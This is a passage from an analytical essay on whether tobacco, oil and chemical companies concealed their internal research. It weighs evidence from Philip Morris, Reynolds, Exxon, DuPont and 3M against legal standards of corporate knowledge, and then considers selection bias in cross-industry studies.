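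The companies' defence is weakest on secondhand smoke. According to the European Environment Agency, the tobacco industry began in the 1970s to influence how researchers collected, interpreted and publicised data on the subject. Meanwhile, Philip Morris kept its own experiments in Cologne to itself.

### ExxonMobil's published science

ExxonMobil has a better claim to openness than the cigarette companies. Its scientists published in ordinary journals, worked with universities and helped write four of the IPCC's major reports. When Supran and Oreskes published their study of 187 documents in 2017, ExxonMobil replied that its critics had admitted they were wrong to accuse it of hiding research and had "shifted to a new thesis".

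The two researchers called this a straw man in a 2017 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*. They wrote that they had never accused the company of suppressing research, and that they had said in the study that this was not the question. They were asking whether the company's public statements matched the research. Some campaigners have been less careful, such as Regunberg and Arkush, who wrote about the 1992 paper on Arctic drilling as if the company had hidden it.

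In the same reply, ExxonMobil said, "Our statements have been consistent with our understanding of climate science". Publishing in journals can't establish this, because few readers of *The New York Times* would have looked up the papers behind an advertisement. If the company's scientists agreed with everyone else's, as its argument about "global understanding" implies, then its 2004 advertisements questioning the human role in climate change contradicted both groups.

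Complaints about selective quotation deserve more attention. Supran and Oreskes had 32 internal documents from ExxonMobil, which had given New York's attorney general about three million by November 2017. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reviewed 4.2 million and closed its inquiry in August 2018 without taking action. These figures come from ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021), which also traces the campaign against the company to a 2012 meeting of activists and lawyers in La Jolla, California, and notes that Rockefeller charities paid for some of the journalism.

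ExxonMobil's *Notice of Removal* (2019), which moved the Massachusetts case to federal court, quotes the aims of a 2016 meeting at the Rockefeller Family Fund. One was to establish in the public's mind "that Exxon is a corrupt institution". The company accused the state of using consumer law as a pretext to impose its own energy policy, and asked whether the First Amendment allowed a court to punish a company for advertising its opinions on climate policy.

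People who set out to show that Exxon is corrupt might well overlook a reassuring memorandum, but their motives do not change what Roger Cohen wrote in 1982. ExxonMobil has posted some of the internal papers that journalists found and challenged the public to read them all, a tactic that Stanton Glantz says backfired on Brown and Williamson. ExxonMobil also has the unpublished papers, and could post them if they put the known ones in a better light.

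The millions of documents that regulators examined are also weaker evidence than they seem. Most of them probably concern the company's recent finances, which both inquiries ended up focusing on. Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, first investigated whether the company's old research contradicted its public statements, but in 2016 he changed his focus to its accounting. He may have found little in the older files, or decided that recent statements to investors would be easier to prosecute.

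### What the New York court decided

New York's October 2018 lawsuit against ExxonMobil concerned two figures the company used for the cost of future climate rules. The first, a "proxy cost", assumed that governments would make emissions more expensive, and the company used it to forecast world energy demand. ExxonMobil expected this cost to reach about $80 a ton in most rich countries by 2040. The second was a separate estimate of what a particular project's emissions would cost, which planners used to evaluate that project. The state alleged that the company led investors to believe it applied the proxy cost, the higher and published figure, to its projects. Fortune's *Exxon Climate Claims Called Potentially 'False and Misleading'* (2017) reports that Schneiderman told a court that year that the exercise "may be a sham", and that at least one oil sands project might have shown a loss if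 the company had used the published figure.

Justice Barry Ostrager heard eighteen witnesses over twelve days, without a jury. After the evidence was presented, the state dropped its two fraud claims, which would have required proof of intent and of investors' reliance on ExxonMobil's statements. The two remaining claims required the state to show only that the company had probably made a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would have considered important.

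Ostrager (2019), in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, found that the state had not shown even this. No investor testified to being misled, and he found that the investment community had "essentially ignored" the company's 2014 reports on climate risk. The state's expert recalculated 27 of the company's financial models using the higher cost. But 24 of them concerned Alberta, which has its own emissions rules, and the projects still earned an average return of 12.7 per cent. Ostrager added that the abandoned fraud claims would also have failed.

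The alleged misstatements ran from December 2013 to 2016. Ostrager did not decide what Exxon's scientists had told managers in the 1970s and 1980s, whether the advertorials contradicted the scientists, or whether ExxonMobil had deceived people who bought its petrol. He wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he did not mean to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

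Both sides claimed more than the verdict supported. Letitia James, attorney general by the time of the trial, said the case had revealed "materially false, misleading and confusing representations", according to PBS, although Ostrager had just found no material misrepresentations. She did not appeal. ExxonMobil (2020) told a federal court that the verdict had "exonerated" it on every claim New York had made. That was true, but the company also cites the verdict in its answer to the "Exxon Knew" campaign, which is mostly about matters Ostrager never considered.

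The ruling is still good evidence for the company on the narrower question. New York had subpoena power and millions of pages of documents, and it did not have to prove intent, but it could not prove any material misstatement to investors about carbon costs. According to ExxonMobil, Massachusetts later dropped the claim that had failed in New York from its own suit. This did not affect Massachusetts's consumer fraud claims, which E&E News' *N.Y. loses 'round one,' but fight against Big Oil isn't over* noted had no equivalent in the New York case.

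### Who knew first

Comparing the dates of the internal finding and the first public one can test the argument that outsiders already knew. DeNoble had a manuscript in 1982 and Corrigall and Coen published in 1989, so Philip Morris was seven years ahead. But the Australian group had published the more basic finding in 1977, five years before DeNoble's manuscript.

| Finding | Found internally | First public finding | Lead time | Company conceded |
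|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes are linked to lung cancer | 1953 (Reynolds) | 1950 | 3 years behind | 1999 (Philip Morris, citing the medical consensus) |
| Nicotine is addictive | 1962–63 (British American Tobacco, Brown and Williamson) | 1942 | About 20 years behind | 1999 (Philip Morris, of smoking) |
| Rats will press a lever for nicotine | 1982 (Philip Morris) | 1977; late 1960s in monkeys | 5 years behind or more | 1999, as above |
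| Rats do so reliably without food as a prompt | 1982 (Philip Morris) | 1989 | Up to 7 years ahead | 1999, as above |
| Smokers compensate for weaker cigarettes | 1978 or earlier (British American Tobacco) | 1968–75, in part | Disputed | No clear date; a court ordered corrections in 2006 |
| Sidestream smoke is more toxic to rats than mainstream smoke | Early 1980s (Philip Morris) | 2004–05, from the company's own papers | About 20 years ahead | No clear date; a court ordered corrections in 2006 |
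| Carbon dioxide will warm the planet by a projected amount | 1977 (Exxon) | 1970 | 7 years behind | By 2017, when it called the risk "clear" |

Several of these dates are debatable. Each internal date comes from the earliest document found, so the companies may have known sooner. Outside studies between 1977 and 1989 gave partial evidence that rats would work for nicotine alone, so Philip Morris was at most seven years ahead on that finding. Its lead on sidestream smoke may have been longer than estimated, because outsiders had not matched the result themselves.

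Counting from the first publication also favours the companies, since a single neglected paper is enough to put them behind published science. Johnston's 1942 article did not persuade the medical profession. Compared with the Surgeon General's 1988 report, Yeaman was 25 years ahead on addiction. Smokers would have learned more from hearing that a cigarette company's own lawyer considered nicotine addictive than from one more scientist suggesting it.

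On lung cancer, addiction and global warming, the companies were barely ahead of outside scientists, if at all, and the complaint against them is that they told the public something different from what their own people believed. On climate research, this is the only accusation against Exxon that survives, and it holds up best for statements made after the IPCC's 2001 report. The documents available now don't support the accusation that Exxon kept climate findings secret.

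The cigarette companies contradicted their own scientists about cancer and addiction for decades, and they also kept some results to themselves, most clearly the sidestream experiments and the work on nicotine and acetaldehyde. They kept fewer secrets than many accounts suggest, and Rowell deserves some credit for showing that. But he compared scientific findings, while Kessler was deciding whether executives had lied, and they could lie about findings that were already public.

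The remaining questions about tobacco are narrow. Notes of what New York executives and their lawyers said in the summer of 1983, if they exist and are not privileged, would show why Philip Morris withdrew DeNoble's paper. Comparing all the Cologne reports with the toxicology literature year by year would show more exactly how far the company's research on sidestream smoke was ahead of published work.

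Much more of the record is missing for oil. The internal Exxon projections that outsiders have seen stop in 1985. If the company made more alarming forecasts in the 1990s and did not publish them, that would revive the accusation of secrecy. Drafts of the advertorials with the approvers' comments would show whether the company's scientists saw them and objected. Massachusetts may already have some of these papers.

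## Whether the companies believed what they said, and whether they avoided finding out

A chief executive may not know everything the company's chemists know, although both critics and defenders tend to assume so. An executive can hear bad news and refuse to accept it, and a company can organise its research so that little bad news reaches its executives. If that happened at the tobacco and oil companies, the gap between their research and their public statements came more from self-deception, or from a decision not to find out, than from lying about settled knowledge.

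The advertisements would read the same in every case, but the internal papers should differ.

| Explanation | Papers that would support it | Papers that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives lied | Private acceptance of a finding by someone who then denied it or approved a denial | Private arguments among executives that the finding is wrong |
| Executives sincerely doubted | Objections written for colleagues, which continue after the company has nothing to gain from them | Plans to spread doubt that discuss its effect on the public and ignore whether it is justified |
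| The company avoided finding out | Lists of forbidden subjects, cancelled experiments, lawyers' advice against doing a study | Ambitious studies whose results reached senior managers |

One company's files could contain all of these papers, because its scientists, lawyers and executives may have believed different things. Avoidance is the hardest to prove, because when it works, nobody runs the experiment and there is no result to find. It also implies that someone suspected the answer, since people rarely go to much trouble to avoid a result they don't expect.

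### Lawyers and the Council for Tobacco Research

After the *Frank Statement* of 1954, the manufacturers set up a body to pay for outside research, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). A Scientific Advisory Board assessed scientists' grant applications, but company lawyers handled the council's "special projects", which the board did not review. The companies paid about $18.3 million for these projects between 1966 and October 1990, according to *CTR Special Projects*, an entry in SourceWatch, an online encyclopaedia critical of the industry. Reynolds and Philip Morris each contributed roughly $6 million.

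Many of the projects in the 1980s concerned secondhand smoke, including one budgeted at $855,000 to work out how to measure people's exposure to it. PBS's *Science to Order* reports that special projects money also went to scientists who testified as experts before Congress and state legislatures. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), one of the five journal papers about the Brown and Williamson documents, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects, contrary to what the industry told the public. Kessler counted letters about paying for special projects among the companies' acts of mail fraud, and the D.C. Circuit cited them as examples when it upheld her ruling.

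The companies used special projects to get helpful answers, which is different from avoiding answers. A lawyer who needs an expert witness will naturally pay for work by someone likely to be a good one. Some of the work was ordinary science. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies complained that the government had classed a Yale medical professor's funding request as fraud, although he went on to publish his results.

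A 1978 memorandum is better evidence of avoidance. Somebody outside Lorillard sent it to Alexander Spears, a senior scientist at the company, and proposed a list of "Subjects to Be Avoided" by the council. The government argued that Spears never objected. The companies replied that nobody adopted the proposal, and that it would be a "Kafka-esque world" if people were taken to agree with every memo they didn't answer. That is a fair point about Spears, but the memo still shows that somebody thought the industry might welcome such a list.

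In another case, lawyers advised the council not to fund research on how nicotine affects the central nervous system. Sheldon Sommers, a member of the advisory board, protested that the council should rename itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research, CLIPT for short". The council funded the study two months later. Sommers stayed, and testified that he would have left if lawyers had generally been involved in funding decisions. The companies cite this as proof that the board was independent. But we know about this proposal only because Sommers objected in writing. Scientists may have dropped other proposals after a lawyer privately objected, or never submitted them.

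Addison Yeaman, the Brown and Williamson lawyer who had called nicotine addictive in 1963, later described the council as the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*. He said its budget was hard to justify because the industry was "trying to prove a negative". Yeaman had seen good evidence to the contrary, so his remark does not sound like self-deception.

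Lawyers also reviewed the companies' internal research. Patrick Sirridge, of the law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon, drafted a report for Philip Morris about Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele's nicotine papers. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* quotes the undated draft. Sirridge explained that tolerance is a recognised sign of addiction, that the industry maintained nobody had demonstrated it for nicotine, and that these experiments showed it in animals. He warned that publication would have "undesirable implications for smoking and health litigation". He had read the papers closely and understood why they mattered, so he was not avoiding the findings.

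### The agreement not to test on animals in-house

The government alleged that the cigarette companies had a "Gentlemen's Agreement" under which any company that found a way to make a safer cigarette would share it, and no American company would test its own brands on live animals in its own laboratories. The ban on in-house animal testing would have let each company say that it had no evidence of its own that its cigarettes caused disease.

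The companies admitted there was some evidence that they had promised to share discoveries, but said the government had known about the promise. Notes of a May 1968 meeting record executives telling Wilbur Cohen, the secretary of health, education and welfare, that they had informally agreed to share them. The companies conceded only that various people in the industry "may have believed" in an agreement not to do animal tests. One of them was Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's research chief. In 1968 he urged his company to do more biological research, partly because he thought competitors were already doing it despite a gentleman's agreement.

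In March 1970 Reynolds closed its biology laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where scientists had been exposing animals to smoke. The company dismissed about two dozen people, and its lawyers collected their notebooks. Plaintiffs have argued that Reynolds did this to honour the agreement. In their brief, the companies called the allegations of suppressed research "simply mistaken" and said that the industry had continued biological research in its own laboratories and through contractors.

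Philip Morris certainly continued animal research, at its laboratory in Cologne and later with DeNoble's rats in Richmond. DeNoble may not have broken even the letter of the agreement, since he gave his rats nicotine and not smoke from Philip Morris brands. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would not have paid for either programme. Philip Morris seems to have wanted the results, and to have cared a good deal about which country they were kept in and who could read them.

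Reynolds fits the avoidance explanation better because it closed a laboratory that could have produced unwelcome results. But closing the laboratory prevented only future findings. The lawyers who collected the laboratory's notebooks probably suspected that they contained something damaging, so Reynolds may have been hiding old results as well as avoiding new ones.

### Destroyed and edited papers

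In 2002 an Australian judge ruled that a British American Tobacco subsidiary had destroyed thousands of documents to defeat lawsuits by smokers, and struck out its defence in a case brought by Rolah McCabe, who had lung cancer. That August a former general counsel of British American Tobacco admitted under oath that one purpose of its "document retention policy" was to keep documents out of litigation. The company had denied ever destroying documents for that reason in the US government's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. *Tobacco Industry Statements in the Department of Justice Lawsuit* (2002), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform wrote for Representative Henry Waxman, compares the denial with the ruling. An Australian appeal court overturned the ruling that December, three months after the staff finished the report.

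The government presented part of the same account to Kessler through Fred Gulson, a former in-house lawyer for an Australian tobacco company, and John Welch, who had run the Tobacco Institute of Australia. The companies called both men biased and said that Welch's papers proved the institute had no retention policy while he was there.

Two other disputes concerned what scientists wrote down. Jeffrey Wigand complained that a Brown and Williamson lawyer had cut the minutes of a scientific meeting in Vancouver. The companies replied that the original minutes survived in their files and that the meeting did not report research findings. British American Tobacco had a "mental copy" rule about how scientists should describe their work. The companies said that it affected only the wording, not the data.

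Destroying a damaging document makes sense only if somebody knows it is damaging, so the destruction of papers is evidence of concealment rather than ignorance. Rules about wording, however, can keep executives from learning what their scientists found. If scientists learn to describe a result so that it will not alarm a hostile reader, the description may not alarm their own chief executive either, and he may be sincere when he says he has seen nothing conclusive.

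### Doubts about cancer and secondhand smoke

Before 1964, many scientists outside the industry doubted whether smoking caused cancer. The companies' brief cites Lewis Robbins, who ran cancer control at the US Public Health Service and concluded in 1961 that there was "no proof" of a causal link. He did not expect anyone to settle the question in his lifetime. Several section heads at the National Cancer Institute also wanted experimental evidence before they would call smoking a cause. The government conceded in its own brief that the companies' statements from this period "may not have been literally false".

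After the Surgeon General's 1964 report, the companies defended their doubts by appealing to a stricter standard of proof. Lorillard was still doing so in sworn answers in 2002. It accepted that, by an "epidemiological" standard based mainly on statistics, smoking could be a cause of lung cancer. It also described a "more rigorous traditional scientific standard", which required either an understanding of the biological mechanism or experiments in which animals that inhaled smoke developed lung cancer like that in humans.

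Someone could sincerely hold this view. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid adviser to the British industry, doubted the link until he died in 1962. But under Lorillard's stricter standard, doctors would have had to withhold judgement on smoking for decades while people died. The alleged agreement also discouraged the companies from running in-house the kind of experiments this standard required, which would have let them keep doubting indefinitely. Contractors did run some inhalation studies, so the industry did not shut off this evidence completely.

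Few company scientists seem to have shared the doubts. William Farone said he never met a Philip Morris scientist who did. Robert DiMarco, the head of research at Reynolds, may have come close to telling his superiors that smoking caused disease. The government used memos from late 1982 and early 1983 to argue that he had accepted this, and that executives then began a "re-education campaign" to change his mind. Wayne Juchatz, a Reynolds lawyer involved in the episode, testified that the idea that anyone had "flipped" DiMarco was "nonsense", and that he had merely been worried about advertising one cigarette as safer than another. DiMarco testified that the legal department did not run his research, and according to the companies' brief he eventually got all the programmes he asked for.

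If the government was right, this was an attempt at organised self-deception, which is rare in the record. Companies mostly controlled what their scientists published, without trying to change what they believed.

The companies had a better case for sincere doubt about secondhand smoke. Only one of three major scientific reviews published in 1986 concluded outright that it caused disease in non-smokers. According to the companies, the Surgeon General wrote privately that year that it was "supportable" to say the available data did not establish a health hazard. An executive could therefore have believed in 1986 that the question was still open. But such doubt would not excuse the Tobacco Institute's claim that Takeshi Hirayama's statistics contained an error, because Kessler found that the institute knew the claim was false.

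### Philip Morris's private debate about addiction

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Philip Morris scientists argued privately that blaming smoking on nicotine alone was too simple. Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018), in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, reconstructed this debate from 153 company documents. In slides from 1995, they described nicotine as only one cause of smoking, alongside biological, psychological and social factors. Company scientists thought quitting was "not simply a matter of replacing the nicotine".

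An internal "Statement of Position" the next year added the evidence that nicotine replacement often failed to help people quit, and that some people, known as chippers, smoked regularly for years without becoming dependent. The company concluded that calling nicotine addictive might be "good public health", but "it does not appear to be good science". A 1997 presentation making a similar argument later circulated among the company's senior lawyers.

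Philip Morris needed to dispute that nicotine was addictive while the FDA was trying to regulate cigarettes on the ground that nicotine was an addictive drug. In 1999, several weeks after the government sued, the company said on its website that smoking was addictive as people commonly use the term, and in 2000 it said that it agreed. Its scientists kept disagreeing with the simple account of nicotine after the company no longer needed them to, which is some evidence that their doubt was sincere.

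In February 2000 the company convened a group of pharmacologists and psychologists to review the evidence on addiction. They concluded that smoking was "a complex, highly interactive behavior" and that there was no compelling evidence that people smoked for nicotine's effects on the brain. DeNoble testified that the company's nicotine research around 1980 had taken for granted that people did smoke for those effects. Either the company's scientists had changed their minds or those who believed this had left, as DeNoble had.

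A second group reported to senior managers in 2005 that nicotine by itself could cause dependence in 2 to 50 per cent of users. Elias and colleagues take this to mean that nicotine was not the main reason for compulsive use in the other 50 to 98 per cent. The estimate doesn't quite show that, because someone can smoke mainly for nicotine without being dependent on it. Such a wide range also suggests the group was unsure.

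Many addiction researchers now think that habits, surroundings and cues matter at least as much as nicotine, so the Philip Morris scientists, who were sincere, may have been partly right. Elias and colleagues suspect that Philip Morris's successors have since found it convenient to blame nicotine because doing so helps them sell other nicotine products. They also acknowledge that the archive is fragmentary, that many documents are still privileged, and that they found nothing about this debate after 2006.

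None of this excuses the executives who testified to Congress in 1994. The scientists doubted that nicotine explained all of addiction, whereas William Campbell, Philip Morris's chief executive, denied that smoking was addictive at all. *Time* quoted another Philip Morris chief executive as saying in a deposition that cigarettes were no more addictive than Gummi Bears. An honest summary of the scientists' view would have been that smoking is addictive and that nicotine is only part of the reason. Farone remembered "widespread acceptance" among executives, scientists and marketing staff that nicotine was mainly responsible for addiction.

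### Exxon's budget cuts and a scientist who changed his mind

Exxon shut down its tanker project in 1982 and cut its climate modelling over the next few years. It attributed the cuts to its budget. Oil prices were falling, the company was reducing its spending generally, and government scientists were studying the same questions. But the cuts came soon after the company's scientists warned managers how much the planet was likely to warm, so the timing may look suspicious.

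The order of the cuts suggests that Exxon was not trying to avoid bad news. It cut the tanker project, which measured how much carbon dioxide the ocean absorbed, but kept the modelling that produced the alarming temperature forecasts. Brian Flannery continued modelling, and the company's scientists published temperature projections until 2003. Exxon may still have let the work shrink because nobody senior wanted more of it, and a budget memo would look the same either way.

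Roger Cohen provides the best evidence of sincere doubt. In 1982 he told Exxon that there was a clear scientific consensus and urged the company to publish. After he retired he became a public sceptic. He said in 2008 that he had once found the case for human-caused warming convincing, but that when he studied the details he was appalled at how flimsy it looked. The next year he joined other physicists in asking the American Physical Society to change its statement on climate change.

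Cohen's later opinion shows that a well-informed person from Exxon could honestly doubt the science, and perhaps an executive could too. But he changed his mind when most scientists were becoming more certain, and the change does not alter what he told Exxon's managers in 1982.

### Plans to emphasise doubt

In 1969 somebody at Brown and Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product", probably the most quoted line in the tobacco archive, in a proposal about smoking and health. The companies point out in their brief that the writer also proposed sticking to "well documented facts" and wrote "Truth is our message". So the writer may have believed that the facts favoured cigarettes, or at least that enough of them did.

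Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute is harder to defend. In a May 1972 memo, he told its president that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (quoted by SourceWatch from Kessler's opinion). Panzer described doubt as a way to hold off the industry's opponents and was not discussing whether it was justified, which is what one would expect if the doubts were insincere.

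In September 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on ExxonMobil papers, many of them from Rex Tillerson's years as chief executive, 2006 to 2016. The company began to acknowledge publicly in 2006 that fossil fuels contributed to climate change. According to the *Journal*, its executives were meanwhile discussing how to reduce public concern about warming, and Tillerson questioned how severe the effects would be. The newspaper also described a memo from the late 1980s in which Frank Sprow, Exxon's head of corporate research, argued that any further greenhouse research should protect the value of the company's oil, gas and coal and keep its business options open.

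These papers damage the company more than they damage the case for Tillerson's sincerity. He also disparaged climate models in public, and if he was sceptical in private too, he probably meant it. His opinion contradicted the company's official position, and both contradicted the work of its scientists. Sprow's memo is good evidence of motive. A company that does research to protect its reserves may still get accurate results, as Exxon's scientists did in the early 1980s, but it has a reason to stop when the results no longer help.

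### What the law counts as knowing

Under American law, a spokesman who honestly believes a false statement has not committed fraud, even if he is foolish to believe it. The companies' brief gave the example of James Bowling, the chairman of Philip Morris USA, who told *60 Minutes* in 1973 that smoking was not addictive. The government had not proved that Bowling personally thought otherwise, and the companies argued that the beliefs of other employees "cannot substitute" for that proof.

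Courts treat a company's knowledge and its intent differently. A 1987 case concerned the Bank of New England's failure to report large cash withdrawals. Jurors could combine what different employees knew, so if one knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. But failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, and jurors could not establish that by combining the knowledge of innocent employees. They had to find an employee who acted wilfully, or decide that the bank as an organisation had consciously avoided learning what the rules required.

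A company can know that cigarettes are addictive while its spokesman does not, and his denial is fraud only if someone responsible for it had the necessary state of mind. The D.C. Circuit looked at the people who made, ordered or approved each statement. It accepted that reckless disregard for the truth was enough, and that a court can infer it when the knowledge was so widespread that a senior officer could hardly have missed it.

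The companies asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), Altria Group asked whether a corporation could intend fraud "without any evidence that any particular individual" in it did. R.J. Reynolds (2010) told the court that nobody had found, or even alleged, that any individual said something he believed to be false. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kessler's finding about Joseph Cullman, the Philip Morris president who denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women. On 28 June 2010 the court declined to hear the appeals (*Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, 2010), which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

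Deliberately avoiding a fact can also count as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court set out two requirements for wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Reynolds's executives would meet both requirements if they closed the biology laboratory because they expected it to confirm that smoke harmed animals, but neither if they closed it to save money. Some claims, such as Massachusetts's claims against ExxonMobil on behalf of consumers, do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

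### Scientists, lawyers and executives

The scientists mostly believed the evidence. Claude Teague and Alan Rodgman at Reynolds, Farone and DeNoble at Philip Morris, and Cohen while at Exxon all told their superiors more or less what outside scientists were saying or would soon say. Their honest disagreements were about narrower questions, such as how much of addiction nicotine explains or how reliable climate models are. Few of them avoided finding out, and when an experiment stopped, a manager had usually stopped it.

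Lawyers were responsible for most of the avoidance in the tobacco record, but they were not ignorant themselves. Yeaman and Sirridge both understood the nicotine research and saw what it would mean in court. A lawyer can argue that a claim is unproven without having any opinion about it, and can properly advise a client against creating evidence that will help its opponents. The tobacco lawyers went further when they helped keep finished results from the public while the companies denied what those results showed. The crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege exists for that situation. The privileged files that remain closed probably contain the best evidence of what the lawyers believed. The oil records that outsiders have seen contain little evidence that lawyers ran the science.

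The evidence about what executives knew varies from person to person. Cullman got the facts from his own vice president. Ross Millhiser, if DeNoble's account is right, understood that the rat experiments might hurt his business. For Bowling and many others, we can only infer what they knew from their positions and from what their colleagues knew. Kessler thought it "absurd" that such senior people had no idea their statements were false, and it is hard to disagree about cancer in the 1980s and addiction in 1994. An executive who still believed those statements by then must have made an effort to keep believing them or deliberately avoided asking.

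Sincere doubt is more plausible for the oil executives. Lee Raymond and Rex Tillerson were trained as engineers and publicly expressed doubts for years, and nobody has published a private admission by either man that he accepted his scientists' projections. Recklessness fits the known facts about Raymond better than lying does. In 2005 he was still dismissing the evidence, although he employed scientists who had published findings that contradicted him and would have explained them if he had asked. No court has decided whether he was reckless.

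## Whether tobacco and oil are typical of other industries

Outsiders can follow the arguments inside Philip Morris and Exxon because somebody sued those companies, leaked their papers or found them in an archive. Most companies' files have never been opened, so the tobacco record may show only how the worst companies behave. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group often critical of industry, says in its *Disinformation Playbook* that only a small minority of companies use the tactics it describes, though it finds them in many industries.

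This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by seeing a sample of cases that isn't representative. But the same process also leaves out bad cases, because a company that settles before discovery, keeps its papers under attorney-client privilege or destroys them may never enter the record.

Known cases can overstate how common it is for companies to withhold research, even when most of the companies that do so go undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 companies sell products that might be harmful, and 100 of them withhold damaging research. Lawsuits and leaks open the files of 30 per cent of those 100 and 2 per cent of the other 900. The public can then read the files of 48 companies, 30 of which withheld research. Anyone who generalised from those 48 would put the rate of withholding at 62.5 per cent, when it is really 10 per cent. Yet 70 of the 100 companies that withheld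 research would still be undetected.

The known cases misrepresent other companies to a degree that depends on why people sue. People sue more often because a product has hurt someone and its maker can pay than because they already suspect hidden research. If lawyers sued only on that suspicion, the sample would be very skewed. Smokers sued for forty years before they got much out of the companies' files. A 1998 suit against the chemical company DuPont began over waste it had dumped near one family's land, and discovery turned up decades of toxicity research. So lawsuits probably select for harm more than for concealment. That makes the tobacco record a fairer guide to other companies with dangerous products, but no guide to companies with safe products, which have less to withhold.

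### How the cross-industry studies chose their cases

In 2010 Jenny White and Lisa Bero compared five industries: tobacco, pharmaceuticals, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic) and the industries whose dust causes silicosis (a lung disease). They found six shared tactics. Companies shaped research questions to get the answers they wanted, paid for and published favourable studies, suppressed unfavourable ones, distorted public discussion, influenced scientific standards, and took favourable findings straight to officials and the public.

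White and Bero worked mostly from documents that litigation had made public, so they compared industries whose internal files lawyers had already obtained. Their study is good evidence that cigarette companies were not unique, but it can't show how common the tactics are because it included no industry chosen at random.

For *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) searched databases for reviews of how companies influence science, followed up the references and asked experts for more. They identified eight industries and 19 tactics from 68 works.

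| Industry | Tactics found, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 19 |
| Chemicals and manufacturing | 18 |
| Fossil fuels | 17 |
| Pharmaceuticals and medical technology | 16 |
| Food and drink | 15 |
| Alcohol | 12 |
| Extractive industries, such as mining | 12 |
| Gambling | 10 |

Legg and colleagues found more tactics in industries where lawsuits had released documents, such as tobacco, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, than in gambling and mining, where lawsuits had not. They warn against reading these differences as a ranking of behaviour. Only four of the eight industries were found doing risky research covertly or preventing it, and only four were found using the law to keep evidence from being discovered. These are two of the most secretive tactics, so one would expect low counts if outsiders need internal papers to detect them.

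The table might also reflect real differences, since companies with more to hide may attract more lawsuits, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The study also couldn't have found an innocent industry, because it included only works that examined how companies tried to influence science. It left out industries with too little evidence, such as banking and tanning, rather than counting them as clean.

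Broad reviews also simplify their cases. Legg and colleagues cite the closing of Victor DeNoble's laboratory as an example of research done secretly so that a company could suppress bad results. Philip Morris did suppress some of his results, but it had first let him submit the most important paper to a journal.

### The makers of "forever chemicals"

PFAS are a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. DuPont, which made Teflon, and 3M, which made Scotchgard, were the main American manufacturers. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) checked 39 internal documents dated 1961 to 2006 for White and Bero's six tactics. Robert Bilott, the first lawyer to sue DuPont successfully over PFAS, had obtained all 39 in discovery.

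In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses. A 1970 document described one of them, C8, as "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 DuPont's laboratory gave a related compound to two dogs, and both died two days after a single dose. The company nevertheless told its staff in 1980 that C8 had "a lower toxicity, like table salt".

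DuPont and 3M then asked about workers' pregnancies. Two of eight pregnancies at DuPont produced babies with eye defects, and animal experiments had also raised concerns about eyes. DuPont moved women out of the jobs that exposed them to C8 and presented the change as a precaution. Its prepared answers for employees in April 1981 included the sentence "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". Eight pregnancies are too few to establish a cause, so a lawyer could defend the word "caused". But pregnant workers would have wanted to know about the two babies, and DuPont didn't tell them.

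Gaber and colleagues conclude that the PFAS makers relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufacturing doubt. The difference from tobacco makes sense, because cigarette companies had to argue in public when outside scientists kept publishing. Few outsiders were studying PFAS, so DuPont and 3M had little to rebut. The companies also seem to have avoided some questions. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a 2026 paper, notes that evidence of contaminated drinking water near a DuPont plant led to no intensive effort to understand how the chemicals spread.

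Gaber and colleagues overstate the industry's lead over public health researchers by putting it at forty years. They count from the 1970 toxicity finding to 2011, when a scientific panel funded by a legal settlement began linking C8 to human disease. Outside scientists were reporting liver damage in animals in the 1980s, so comparing similar findings gives a lead of about twenty years, roughly as long as Philip Morris's lead on sidestream smoke. 3M also disclosed some of its findings. Its medical director reported in 1980 that fluorine compounds had built up in workers' blood, though he saw no sign that they were making anyone ill.

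Unlike the cigarette companies, DuPont was legally required to disclose risks. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires manufacturers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency about substantial risks from their chemicals. The agency did not enforce this duty against DuPont until 2004, when it relied on evidence from the 1998 lawsuit, which had been brought for another reason. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.2 million on environmental projects. The total was less than 2 per cent of its annual revenue from the chemical.

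Thirty-nine documents from one lawyer's cases are a small selection, biased against the companies. They cannot show whether DuPont also wrote memoranda urging disclosure, for example, but they are enough to show that the companies had results that the public did not.

### Sugar

The sugar industry's papers came from a university archive that turned up in a Google search in 2010, not from a lawsuit (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015, *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*).

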